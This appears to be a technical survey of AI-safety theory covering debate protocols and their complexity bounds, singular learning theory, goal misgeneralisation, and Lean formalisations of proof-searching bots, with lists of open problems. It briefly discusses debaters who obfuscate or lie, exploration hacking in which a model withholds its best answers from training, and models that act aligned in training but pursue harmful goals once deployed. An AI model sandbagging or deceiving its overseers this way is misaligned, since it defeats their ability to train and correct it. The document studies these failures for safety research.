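The class *P* contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the input's length. *NP* contains the problems for which every "yes" has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. *PSPACE* contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and it includes both *P* and *NP*.

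A polynomial-time judge working alone can decide problems in P. If an AI system supplies proofs, the judge can decide problems in NP. With two debaters who play optimally, the judge can decide everything in PSPACE. A small case shows how. Let x, y and z each be true or false, and consider this statement:

*There is an x such that for every y there is a z for which (x or y) and (y or z) and (not y or not z).*

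The last two conditions together require z to differ from y. Alice claims that the statement is true, and Bob disputes it.

1. Alice chooses x. She makes it true, which satisfies the first condition.
2. Bob chooses y.
3. Alice chooses z and makes it the opposite of y.
4. The judge substitutes the three values, finds that all the conditions hold, and declares Alice the winner.

If Alice had to choose z before Bob chose y, the statement would be false, and Bob would win by setting y equal to z. In both versions, the debater who is right has a winning strategy, and the judge checks only one of the eight combinations of values. With 100 variables, the judge would still check only one of the 2¹⁰⁰ combinations.

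Every problem in PSPACE translates into a statement of this kind. A program with polynomial memory can run for up to 2^m steps, where m is polynomial in the input's length. Alice states what the memory contains halfway through the run, and Bob picks the half he disputes. After m rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. Debates of polynomial length cannot solve problems outside PSPACE, because a program can search through all possible debates while keeping only one in memory.

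The judge needs to read only a small part of the debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, suppose that a circuit of s logic gates could carry out the judge's check. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one that he says is wrong. The judge reads the gate's number, its output and its two inputs, a total of log₂ s + 3 bits, or 43 bits for a trillion gates.

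### What the honest debater has to compute

Irving and colleagues give counting primes as an example. Suppose Alice claims there are 7 primes up to 16, when there are 6.

1. Alice says that 4 are in the range 1–8 and 3 in 9–16. Bob disputes the second count.
2. Alice says that 2 are in 9–12 and 1 in 13–16. Bob disputes the first.
3. Alice says that 1 is in 9–10 and 1 in 11–12. Bob disputes the first.
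4. Alice says that 9 is prime. The judge finds that 9 is 3 × 3, and Bob wins.

A debate over the number of primes up to 2ⁿ takes n rounds. But Bob has to know the correct count for each range, and the best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite takes about 2^(n/2) steps, or about 10³⁰ steps for n = 200. The PSPACE theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Real AI systems have limited computing power, so an honest one may be unable to carry out its winning strategy.

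### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires the honest debater to win with a polynomial amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computation. The paper models human judgement as an oracle that answers yes-or-no questions without revealing how it reaches its answers. It assumes that somebody following fixed instructions could settle the question under debate in T steps, some of which consult the oracle. For a long legal contract, the instructions might be to judge every clause in turn.

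1. Alice writes out all T steps, predicting the human answer wherever the instructions call for one.
2. Bob redoes the steps and names one that is wrong, if he finds any.
3. The judge checks only that step.

If Alice's conclusion is false, at least one step is wrong, and Bob can find it in about the time T that the task takes. If every step is right, there is no error for him to find. The honest debaters each do work of order T log T. The judge needs a fixed number of human answers and time of order l log T, where l is the length of a question to the oracle. For example, a person can settle a dispute about a contract of 10,000 clauses by reading one clause.

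People do not always give the same answer, so a second theorem lets the oracle answer at random. It requires the procedure to be *K-Lipschitz*, meaning that if the chance of a "yes" to each question changes by at most ε, the chance of a final "yes" changes by less than Kε. The judge then needs on the order of K² human answers. K can be as large as T, so the protocol saves human effort only when K is well below √T. The constants in the published protocol are also large, and even K = 1 requires about 20 million answers to the disputed question, although the Lean proof of the theorem uses different constants.

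The judge needs two debaters when the computation includes human judgments. Adi Shamir proved that a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time judge of the answer to any PSPACE problem, but his proof does not apply here. It rewrites the computation as polynomials and evaluates them at numbers other than 0 and 1, and a step such as "ask a person whether this clause is fair" provides no formula to rewrite as a polynomial.

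*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows that one prover is enough if the computation is robust, meaning that its result survives changes to a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers. In the paper's most efficient protocol for this case, the judge spot-checks on the order of 1/ε answers. Using one prover removes the need for two equally capable systems, one of which is honest. The approach does not help with the contract if a single bad clause makes the whole contract bad.

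### Obfuscated arguments

Doubly-efficient debate requires Alice to write out the whole argument in a form that people could check, but such an argument may be far too long. In *recursive debate*, Alice instead splits her claim into q subclaims, Bob picks one to dispute, and Alice splits that one. After d rounds, a person judges the remaining subclaim. The full tree of subclaims has q^d leaves, but the debaters follow only one branch.

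*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes how this can fail. A dishonest debater can make an argument whose flaw neither side can find. For example, let N be the product of two secret primes of about 1,024 bits each, and suppose Alice claims N is prime. Both debaters can run a fast test that shows N is composite without revealing a factor. Alice says there is no factor in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half. One of these claims is false, but Bob would have to factor N to know which. If he guesses, he has to guess right about a thousand times in a row.

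Bob knows that Alice is lying but still loses. If the judge distrusted every argument of this form, the judge would also reject honest ones, since a true claim about a prime number would look the same.

### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Bob only has to estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true and no longer has to find the flaw.

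1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states the probability that the correct answer is "yes". Alice gets a small reward if her answer matches one drawn at random with Bob's probability.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the question into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims, which implies a new probability for the question. If it differs from his earlier figure in the direction that Alice predicted, she gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the opposite direction, she loses.
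4. Alice chooses a subclaim, and the debate continues from Bob's probability for it. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's estimate.

Suppose Alice hides one false subclaim among ten, and neither debater can tell which it is. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be false. He therefore rejects Alice's claim, while giving each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. To benefit, Alice has to find a subclaim where he is badly wrong. She will probably pick a true one, where he is off by only 0.1. If she hides a flaw the same way one level down, his error falls to about 0.01.

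A dishonest Bob can use the same trick against a true argument. Suppose Alice's claim depends on 100 subclaims, all of which are true and provable by her. Bob rejects the claim by saying that exactly one subclaim is false, and that each is equally likely to be the false one. His probability for each subclaim is off by only 0.01, so Alice, who is honest, can point to very little error in any of them.

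The theorem therefore assumes that Alice has a *stable* way to split her claim. A split is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion drawn from those answers is wrong with probability at most ρε. For 100 subclaims that must all be true, ρ is 100. In another case, the conclusion is a majority vote among 99 scientific papers, 66 of which support it. At least 17 of those 66 would have to be wrong to overturn it, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9.

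The potential gains grow by a factor of ρ each round, so catching Bob late makes up for earlier losses. The main theorem has two parts.

- If Alice answers honestly, can answer every subclaim and splits her claims stably, her expected payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does.
- For every strategy of Alice's, Bob has one that limits her average payoff to her share of correct answers times 1/ρ^(d+1), plus a small η. This holds even if she obfuscates.

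An honest Alice who has only unstable arguments can lose, so the protocol rejects some true claims to avoid accepting false ones. The first version of the theorem was wrong because it defined stability through conditional probabilities. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error, and the July 2026 version contains their correction.

Bob's strategy is a circuit of size on the order of q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η², where n is the length of the question and each gate may query Alice's strategy. The factor 2^(3q) is about a billion for q = 10 and about 10⁸⁹ for the 99 papers. This is awkward because stability usually comes from having many pieces of evidence, which makes q large. The proof also gives no practical way to find the circuit, since it builds Bob's estimates by repeatedly correcting them against the true answers.

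### Sampling instead of estimating

In October 2026, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) introduced a protocol that removes several of these weaknesses. When Alice splits a claim, Bob can either show that the split is not ρ-stable, in which case she loses, or pick a subclaim at random, with probabilities he calculates from the structure of the argument.

Alice claims that 66 of the 99 papers support her, and Bob picks one of those 66 claims at random. If her conclusion is false, at least 17 of the claims are false, so he picks a false one with probability at least 17/66, or about 26%. If the argument has three levels of this kind, he reaches a false claim at the bottom at least 1.7% of the time. Repeating the debate 268 times catches the lie with at least 99% probability, whereas the full tree has 970,299 leaves.

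Bob never needs to know which subclaims are false. The guarantee holds for each question separately, whereas the earlier guarantee held on average. Honesty is also a dominant strategy, meaning that it works whatever the opponent does. In general, Bob finds his probabilities by solving an optimisation problem with up to 2^q constraints, so splitting a claim into many subclaims is practical only if the split has a simple structure, such as a vote.

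Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound. If every split in a tree of subclaims has a stability constant of at least ρ and all the questions at the bottom are different, then anyone who checks the conclusion correctly with probability 1 − ε, using the human oracle only by asking it questions, needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d questions. With fewer, the checker rarely looks at some set of answers that would reverse the conclusion if they changed. The count includes questions that Bob answers for himself by predicting the judge.

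A similar argument shows that ρ^d is at least 10,000 for the contract, however Alice divides the work. Suppose all 10,000 clauses must be acceptable. If just one is bad, Bob's sampling has to reach it with probability at least 1/ρ^d. This is true of each clause, and the 10,000 probabilities cannot sum to more than 1, so 10,000/ρ^d is at most 1. Stable debate suits conclusions that rest on overlapping evidence, but when a conclusion depends on every step of a long argument, somebody still has to check each step.

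### What optimal play leaves open about trained debaters

These theorems establish that good strategies exist, but developers have to train systems to use them. In prover-estimator debate, Alice's payoff is evidence of correct answers only if Bob plays close to his best reply, because a dishonest Alice can also score well against a weak Bob. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) therefore requires developers to defend the claim that training has reached an approximate equilibrium. The dominant strategies of Li and colleagues should make this easier, because Bob no longer has to adapt to each change in Alice's strategy.

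Most of the theory also assumes that the debaters know how the judge decides. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. The debaters know only that the judge belongs to some set of possible judges, and they face a series of questions. In each round, one debater proposes an answer and both argue. They see the judge's verdict but never the correct answer. A verdict against the proposed answer may mean that the answer was false or only that the argument for it was weak.

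For some sets of judges, debaters who try to beat each other cannot learn to answer correctly, while debaters who cooperate make only a constant number of mistakes. The reply most likely to win a round may not be the one that reveals the most about the judge. These cases show that the existence of a winning strategy for the honest side does not guarantee that training will find it. Because the cases are constructed, they do not show that competition usually fails.

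Early experimental evidence is encouraging but limited. In a test by Irving and colleagues, debaters took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier that saw nothing else. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. But the debaters could not lie about a pixel, whereas most statements in an ordinary argument can be false.

The guarantee for prover-estimator debate allows wrong answers on a small share of questions, even at equilibrium. The theorem does not rule out that these are the questions where a mistake does the most harm.

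### Judges who make mistakes

Doubly-efficient debate treats the human answer as correct by definition. If people would misjudge one clause in 1,000, they would misjudge about ten in a contract of 10,000 clauses. Alice has to predict these mistakes and build on them, because Bob can win by pointing to any clause where she writes the true answer instead. The debate then reproduces the wrong conclusion that the human judgments lead to.

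A stable argument can tolerate a few scattered errors. Systematic errors are harder to handle because many judges share them and a debater can steer the argument towards them. Irving assumes that the full procedure, with all its human answers, would give a safe result if it were feasible to run. This assumption holds only if the errors are few, or at least mostly in known places.

Errors during training may do even more damage. Lechner and colleagues construct problems where the best deterministic debaters make d mistakes with a perfect judge, but any debaters can be forced to make a number proportional to dk if the judge gives k wrong verdicts. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answers, it can limit the extra mistakes from k wrong labels to about k plus a term that grows like √k.

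### Open questions

Many of these questions come from a list that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published for The Alignment Project, a fund of over £15 million for research on AI alignment and control. The list uses the older definition of stability, which the versions here replace with the corrected one.

- Is there a problem in P for which the judge of a debate must read at least log₂ n + 6 bits for all large input lengths n? This is ready as stated. A "yes" would prove that the problem needs circuits of at least 8n gates, while the best bound that *Debate is efficient with your time* cites for an explicit problem is about 5n.
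- Can the estimator's circuit be polynomial in q? This is ready after a choice of how Bob writes down his probabilities, since a full list has 2^q entries.
- Does finding the estimator require exponential time? The Institute suspects that it does. This is ready after a choice of what information the search may use and of a hardness assumption.
- How accurately must the prover estimate probabilities to know which subclaim to pursue? This is ready after a choice of how to measure the prover's errors.
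- Can a protocol use fewer than ρ^d questions if Bob can solve the same subproblems as Alice? Li and colleagues leave this open. It is ready after a choice of how to model what Bob can compute.
- Can debate still verify a computation if the oracle is wrong on a random subset of questions, or on any subset of limited size? This is ready after a choice of error rate and of a class of computations.
- Does a third debater reduce the number of bits the judge must read? This is ready after a choice of what the third debater is trying to achieve.
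- Can debate guarantee honesty under weaker conditions than correctness? The Institute suggests calling a prover honest if no small circuit with access to its abilities can tell its correct runs from its incorrect ones much better than chance. This is ready after a choice of circuit size and of the weaker stability condition.
- Does a mathematical coincidence that looks outrageously unlikely always have an explanation? The list includes Eric Neyman's formal version for random circuits, the computational no-coincidence conjecture. It is ready after a choice of how to draw the circuits.
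- Is there a natural class of functions that a defender can efficiently protect against backdoors but that no algorithm can efficiently learn? This is not yet a statement, because "natural" has no definition.
- Can a protocol stop debaters from exploiting systematic human bias? This is not yet a statement, because it needs a model of which errors people share and of what the debaters know about them.
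- When do several pieces of evidence count as independent, and can redundancy make an unstable argument in ordinary language stable? Neither is yet a statement, because both need a definition of independence for such arguments.
- Does a computation need less stability if it only has to withstand accidental mistakes? This is not yet a statement, because nobody has defined the difference between an accidental mistake and a strategic one.
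- Can a protocol bring back counterarguments without bringing back obfuscation? This is not yet a statement, because no definition says what would count as a counterargument in the new protocol.
- Can a protocol prevent exploration hacking, in which a debater withholds its best answers so that training never reinforces them? This is not yet a statement, because it needs a model of training in which a debater can act on such a plan.

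## Singular learning theory and what training selects

The debate theorems leave open what training finds, and the same question arises for a single network. Many parameter settings fit the same training data equally well but behave differently on other inputs, and training ends at one of them. Levine cites a proof that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labels, even random ones, on n points in d dimensions. A good fit therefore does not explain why a network does well on new data.

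In CoinRun, testing an agent on more levels with the coin at the end cannot show whether it learned to go right or to reach the coin. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a worse case, in which a model behaves like an aligned one during training but pursues harmful goals once deployed.

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes which solutions a learner favours if it follows Bayes' rule. It is an open question whether the same account holds for gradient descent, the method used to train real networks.

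### Counting near-optimal parameters

Let K(w) measure how far the predictions of a parameter setting w are from the true probabilities, with K(w) = 0 for a perfect fit. (K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the true probability over the predicted one.) Let v(ε) be the volume of settings with K(w) ≤ ε. As ε goes to zero,

v(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the *learning coefficient*, and m is its *multiplicity*. A smaller λ means that near-optimal settings are more plentiful.

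- For K(w) = w² on the interval from −1 to 1, the near-optimal settings are those with |w| ≤ √ε. Their total length is 2√ε, so λ = 1/2 and m = 1.
- For K(a, b) = a²b² on the square from −1 to 1, they are those with |ab| ≤ √ε, a region around the two axes. Its area is 4√ε(1 + ½ ln(1/ε)), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

An ordinary two-dimensional bowl, a² + b², has a near-optimal region of area πε, so λ = 1. When ε is one millionth, the near-optimal region around the axes is about 10,000 times as large as the bowl's.

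If the loss around a minimum is a quadratic bowl in d parameters, the learning coefficient λ is d/2. Neural networks usually have a smaller λ, because some changes to their parameters do not affect what they compute. For example, if all the weights leading out of a hidden neuron are zero, the weights leading into that neuron make no difference to the network's output.

### Watanabe's theorems

Here a Bayesian learner predicts with a mixture of parameter settings, and the weights after it has seen the data are the *posterior*. Its *free energy* Fₙ is minus the logarithm of the probability that the mixture, with its prior weights, gives to n samples. Watanabe proved that

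Fₙ = nSₙ + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a term that stays bounded in probability.

Here nSₙ is the true distribution's total log loss on the sample. He also proved that the expected generalisation error, the divergence between the truth and the learner's predictions, is λ/n plus smaller terms. With λ = 50 and 10,000 samples, it is about 0.005.

The theorems assume that some parameter setting fits the truth exactly, that the parameter space is compact, and that the prior is smooth and positive. K must also be real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. Finally, the mean square of the log-ratio between true and predicted probabilities must be at most a constant times K near the optimum. Leaving out random fluctuations, the argument for the free-energy formula is short:

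1. After n samples, the weight of w relative to a perfect fit is about e^(−nK(w)).
2. Settings with K(w) far above 1/n therefore count for almost nothing, while those below 1/n keep most of their weight.
3. The total weight is roughly v(1/n), which is of order n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1). Taking minus the logarithm gives the formula.

The same argument applies to the neighbourhood of a single solution, which has its own *local learning coefficient*. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, write the log-odds of solution A over solution B as approximately

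n(L_B − L_A) + (λ_B − λ_A) log n,

where L is the loss per sample. Suppose A has a coefficient of 5 and B has 7. If they fit equally well, 1,000 samples favour A by a factor of about a million. If A fits worse by 0.01 per sample, the posterior still favours A until n is about 1,500, and then switches to B. (Both figures ignore the bounded terms.) Such a switch is a Bayesian phase transition.

The generalisation theorem covers only new data from the same source as the training data. If "go right" has a smaller learning coefficient than "reach the coin", training on more levels with the coin at the end will strengthen the preference for the wrong goal.

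### Estimating the local coefficient

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman et al., 2023) estimates the coefficient of a trained network w* by measuring how much its loss rises under small random changes to its weights.

1. They sample settings w near w* with probability proportional to exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²), where β = 1/log n. The first term penalises a high loss, and the second keeps the samples close to w*.
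2. The estimate is nβ times the difference between the average loss of the samples and the loss at w*.

If the loss is w² and γ is negligible, the samples have a mean square of 1/(2nβ), and the estimate is 1/2, the correct value. In practice, the sampler is gradient descent on small batches of data with Gaussian noise added at every step.

The estimates matched the theoretical values for deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters. These networks only multiply their input by a series of matrices. Nobody knows the true values for ordinary networks, so researchers compare estimates for similar networks. For the image classifier ResNet18, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were associated with lower estimated coefficients and higher test accuracy.

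### Experiments on language models

*Developmental interpretability* is the attempt to detect new structure inside a network by following such estimates during training. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) describes five stages in a small language model. The model first learns common pairs of tokens, then longer patterns. Next it forms attention heads that attend to the previous token, then heads that continue repeated sequences. Researchers have not identified the main change in the fifth stage. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), estimated coefficients change at points that coincide with such events, but researchers have matched the two only after training and have not predicted a transition in advance. Levine reports that researchers have used related estimators to find tens of thousands of candidate structures in a language model with over a billion parameters.

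Wang and Murfet used the theory to change what networks learn. In a language model with 3 million parameters, they gave some tokens more or less weight in training, which sped up or delayed the formation of the circuit that continues repeated sequences. They also trained transformers to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fitted the training data perfectly, "the brackets nest properly" and "there are equally many of each kind". The string ")(" satisfies only the second. Wang and Murfet measured how each training example affected each rule's coefficient, then changed the data to raise the coefficient of the rule they did not want. When they retrained, the share of models that learned each rule shifted.

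This is better evidence than a match found afterwards. But the examples that mattered most were almost nested or almost equal strings, which might influence gradient descent for reasons unrelated to the coefficient.

### Bayes' rule and gradient descent

Bayesian learning and gradient descent can select different minima of the loss x⁴y², which is zero on both axes. The local learning coefficient is 1/4 on the vertical axis, where x = 0, and 1/2 on the rest of the horizontal axis, so a Bayesian posterior concentrates on the vertical axis. Gradient descent in continuous time keeps x² − 2y² constant, so from the point (2, 1) it converges to (√2, 0), on the horizontal axis.

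Noise can change the outcome. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) studies gradient descent with random noise of equal strength in every direction, in the limit of small learning rates. For this loss, a heuristic calculation gives a pull of −2/x along the horizontal axis. This pull draws the process to the origin, after which it moves onto the vertical axis and stays there. For general real-analytic losses, Larsson derives a candidate for the limiting motion, in which the parameters pass only to more degenerate regions.

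Larsson does not prove that the noisy process converges to this motion. The noise in real training also comes from the choice of examples, so it varies with the parameters and direction. His limit concerns small learning rates on a fixed dataset, while Watanabe's concerns growing datasets.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives conditions under which stochastic gradient descent approximately samples from a version of the posterior. They include small steps, small batches, gradient noise that changes slowly with the parameters, and enough training to reach equilibrium, which is a strong assumption for a large network. Higher learning rates and smaller batches act like a higher temperature, while using all the data at each step gives the zero-temperature limit. This fits the ResNet18 results, where noisier training led to lower coefficients.

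The main evidence against a close correspondence is that the training method affects which solution a network learns. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), networks learned addition modulo 31 under different learning rules. Measurements pointed to the same general algorithm in every network, but one rule produced networks that relied on more frequencies. The posterior alone cannot explain that difference, because it depends on the architecture, the data and the prior, but not on the learning rule.

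Wang and Murfet call the correspondence a hypothesis. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) partly avoids the question by treating the neighbourhood of the parameters that training reached as a small Bayesian model. This makes the coefficient a reasonable description of a trained network, but it does not explain why training led there. The present evidence is much stronger for using the coefficient to describe trained networks than for using it to predict where training will lead.

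### Modular addition and single frequencies

Levine poses three exact problems about selection, and no solution to any of them appears to have been published since he listed them in September 2026. The first, MAIS-06, is about a network that adds two numbers modulo an odd number p:

f(a, b) = Σⱼ Vⱼ (u′ⱼ(a) + u″ⱼ(b))².

Each hidden neuron j looks up one number for a and one for b, adds them, squares the sum, and multiplies a vector of output scores Vⱼ by the result. The network has at least 2p − 1 hidden neurons. An exact fit gives the right answer a score of 1 and every other answer a score of 0, for all p² inputs.

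In some exact fits, each neuron uses a single frequency k, so its two tables are constants plus combinations of cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p). Researchers found essentially this algorithm in trained networks. MAIS-06 is the question of whether, within a closed ball that contains such a fit, every exact fit with the smallest local coefficient has this form, ignoring neurons that contribute nothing. The answer is trivially yes for p = 3, which has only one frequency. The first nontrivial case is p = 5 with nine neurons.

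A different criterion, maximising the margin between the right answer and the best wrong one, does force every neuron to have a single frequency. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) restates this theorem by Depen Morwani and colleagues, which covers networks of this kind with at least 4(p − 1) neurons. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) also reports that gradient training left one frequency in each neuron.

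Training does not always have this effect. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) refutes a related conjecture from Levine's collection about a single neuron with the ReLU activation, which outputs zero for negative inputs. Suppose the neuron is active only for 0 + 0, and its output weights count against the right answer. Gradient descent lowers its activity to zero, and then the gradient vanishes and the weights stop changing. Every frequency then has the same share of the weights' variation, 2/(p − 1), where p is the modulus, or a half for p = 5. Random initialisation produces such a failure with positive probability. MAIS-06 remains open because it concerns the geometry of exact fits, not the path of training.

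### Opposing staircases

MAIS-07 concerns deep linear networks that learn a target matrix, whose singular values s measure the strength of its independent components, or modes. In a two-layer network with small, suitably aligned initial weights, the learned strength a of each mode follows τ da/dt = 2a(s − a). With τ = 1 and a starting value of 0.001, a mode with s = 1 is half learned at time 3.5, and one with s = 0.5 at time 6.2. If the singular values are far enough apart, the loss falls in steps, with a plateau before each one.

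Levine asks whether some measure like the local learning coefficient rises as the loss falls. The coefficient is undefined on a plateau because it applies only to minima. *The Thalweg and the Loss Landscape of Deep Linear Networks without Hessians* (2026) proves that every critical point of a deep linear network is a global minimum or a saddle. As a candidate measure, Levine suggests taking the parameter settings whose loss is within ε of a saddle's, above or below, and using the exponent that relates their volume to ε.

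This candidate does not rise from plateau to plateau in a two-layer network:

1. Take a mode of strength s that the network has not learned, and let x and y be its small coefficients in the two layers. They change the loss by −sxy + x²y²/2.
2. The change is within ε when |xy| is at most about ε/s. The area of that region is of order ε log(1/ε), so the exponent is 1.
3. The other directions can remove the logarithm but cannot change the exponent, because the loss already curves both up and down in this plane.

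The exponent is therefore 1 on every plateau. If there is only one mode, it falls to 1/2 at the minimum. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) uses a calculation like step 1 to show that the intermediate plateaus are saddles with a direction of downward curvature.

One could also count only the modes learned so far as the target, which turns each plateau into a minimum. For two layers of 2 × 2 matrices, the coefficient is then 3/2 before any mode is learned, 2 after the first, and still 2 after the second. Miki Aoyagi's formula for the coefficients of deep linear networks should help with the general case.

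### When a network follows a proxy

MAIS-08 reduces CoinRun to one dimension. A two-layer network learns by gradient descent to imitate optimal play. The coin is in a random place in a fraction ε of episodes and at the right end in the rest. The problem is to find the probability, over random initial weights, that the trained network goes right in a state where the coin is on the left.

For linear policies, what training selects depends on how the input is encoded. Suppose the policy's inputs are a constant 1 and the coin's displacement d, which is positive when the coin is to the right. In training, d is always at least 1, and the correct move is always "right". With the logistic loss, gradient descent converges in direction to the weights with the largest margin.

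- If the input is (1, d), those weights are proportional to (1, 1). With the coin three steps to the left, the score is 1 − 3 = −2, so the policy goes left, towards the coin.
- If the input is (1, d/10), they are proportional to (1, 0.1). The score in the same state is 1 − 0.03 = 0.97, so the policy goes right.

Training data with the coin one step to the left would make both policies follow the coin in the limit. The problem is open for two-layer networks of finite width, even when ε is 0 and the network has only two hidden neurons.

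*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a general result about when such failures are possible. If two goals have the same optimal policies in every training environment but different ones elsewhere, a training process that may return any capable agent that is optimal in training may return one with the wrong goal. MAIS-08 is the problem of finding the probability of that outcome, which the result does not give. The problem also avoids a gap in the original account of goal misgeneralisation by Lauro Langosco and colleagues. As *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out, that account does not define how low an agent's reward must be to count as a failure.

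### Open questions

- Does the smallest local coefficient force single frequencies in MAIS-06? This is ready as stated, if it is read as a claim about every closed ball that contains a single-frequency fit.
- Does a single neuron almost surely end with one frequency if its activation is softplus, a smooth version of ReLU that is positive everywhere? Memana leaves this open. It is ready as stated.
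- For the loss x⁴y², does Larsson's noisy process converge in distribution to the motion he describes? This is ready as stated. The general case is ready after a choice of how to join the motions in different regions.
- Does a suitable invariant rise along the staircase in MAIS-07? This is ready after a choice of invariant.
- How likely is the network in MAIS-08 to follow the proxy? This is ready after a choice of track length, encoding, activation, initial distribution and stopping rule, and of a specific formula or bound to prove.
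- Which frequencies does a network trained on modular addition use, and with what probability? This is a case of Levine's MAIS-05, which covers all finite groups. It is ready after a choice of p, width, penalty on large weights, and threshold for counting a frequency as used.
- Does stochastic gradient descent select the same solutions as the Bayesian posterior? This is not yet a statement, because nobody has fixed which model of the noise, how long a training run and what degree of agreement it refers to.
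- Can local coefficients predict when a model will become less honest? AISI asks this about changes in both capability and honesty. It is not yet a statement, because "honesty" has no definition here.

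## Results already checked by a proof assistant

Most of the theorems described so far have only written proofs, which people check by reading. A few also have proofs in Lean. Lean checks these proofs, but a person still has to check the theorem's statement and the *trusted definitions*, which are all the definitions that the statement uses, directly or through other definitions. Definitions that appear only inside the proof don't need this check, because a mistake there can at worst make the proof fail.

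### The logic of provability

Foundation is a Lean library of mathematical logic from the Formalized Formal Logic project, whose main developers are Shogo Saito and Mashu Noguchi. It contains proofs of both of Gödel's incompleteness theorems. Its version of the second theorem applies to every consistent theory that includes a certain fragment of Peano arithmetic and whose axioms a program can recognise. Lawrence Paulson had earlier checked both theorems in Isabelle, another proof assistant.

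Reservoir, Lean's package index, lists provability logic among both developers' areas. The library's book has what the usual proof of Löb's theorem needs, the diagonal lemma and the three rules for □, but it does not list the theorem among its main results. The third rule, □A → □□A, follows from a more general theorem, provable inside arithmetic, that every true sentence of the form "some number passes this test" has a proof. □A has this form because it means that some number codes a proof of A.

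The main trusted definition is the arithmetical formula for "T proves A", which is long because it codes terms, formulas and derivations as numbers. As a check, Foundation includes a proof that the formula is true of a sentence exactly when T proves that sentence. This is not enough by itself, because a formula found by J. Barkley Rosser is true of the same sentences if T is consistent, yet T can prove that Rosser's formula is false of 0 = 1. A reader therefore also needs proofs that Foundation's formula satisfies the three rules, since Rosser's does not satisfy all of them.

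Saito and Noguchi mostly prove that a sentence holds in every model of the theory, instead of writing a derivation inside arithmetic. This lets them use ordinary algebra from mathlib. The completeness theorem for first-order logic then guarantees that a derivation exists, but doesn't show how long it is.

### Programs with limited proof searches

Programs such as DupocBot search only for proofs of up to k symbols, so formalising them requires a measure of proof length. Duclaux and colleagues built their Lean development on Foundation and added such a measure. They note that A. M. Berns had already formalised FairBot and similar programs in Lean, with no limit on the length of proofs.

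The development has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas, and took about two months. Duclaux and colleagues designed the definitions and statements, and AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable models wrote most of the Lean code.

| Part of the development | Lines |
|---|---|
| The proof system, the programs, and a bounded Löb theorem that rests on one assumption | 23,000 |
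| A proof of that assumption | 96,000 |
| Outcomes for pairs of programs | 20,000 |
| Programs with partial information | 14,000 |
| Reading guide and audit | 6,000 |

The assumption is that when a sentence has a proof of n symbols, the system can prove that such a proof exists using a number of symbols at most polynomial in n. Critch and colleagues had assumed a stronger bound, proportional to n. The completeness theorem doesn't give proof lengths, so the agents had to bound them explicitly, which took more code than everything else combined.

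A reader must trust Foundation and ten definitions. Three of them fix the language and axioms, the length of a proof, and the formula for "has a proof of at most k symbols". Three more fix how arithmetic refers to programs and formulas. The last four determine what a program does: the form of the hypotheses it can test, the exact sentence it searches for, how a simulated program refers to the two players, and which action results. One file restates all ten in a simpler setting for readers.

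With these definitions, the theorem about DupocBot and CupodBot has a one-line statement:

```lean
OutcomeSpecA .universal (bot DupocBot) (bot CupodBot) (some (.D, .C))
```

It means that for every k, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

Proofs here are trees, and a proof's length is the total number of symbols in the formulas listed at every node, including formulas repeated from the previous node. Another reasonable convention would give shorter proofs. The choice of convention hardly matters for a theorem about all sufficiently large k, but it could matter where the outcome depends on whether a proof of roughly k symbols fits within k.

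Nine of the 78 pairings among the twelve programs are of that kind, including DupocBot against DBot. For each, Duclaux and colleagues prove a two-part theorem that gives one outcome if the proof fits and another if it does not. An automatic check makes sure that every pairing has either a proved outcome or such a theorem, so no unsolved case can be left out.

This makes it possible to measure how much the unsolved cases matter. In simulated populations of eight programs, where the more successful programs spread, every population reached full cooperation under the assumption that the proofs do not fit, and 95.9% did under the opposite assumption.

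### Doubly-efficient debate

In *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result* (November 2023), Irving announced a Lean proof of a theorem about doubly-efficient debate. He described the theorem as fairly simple.

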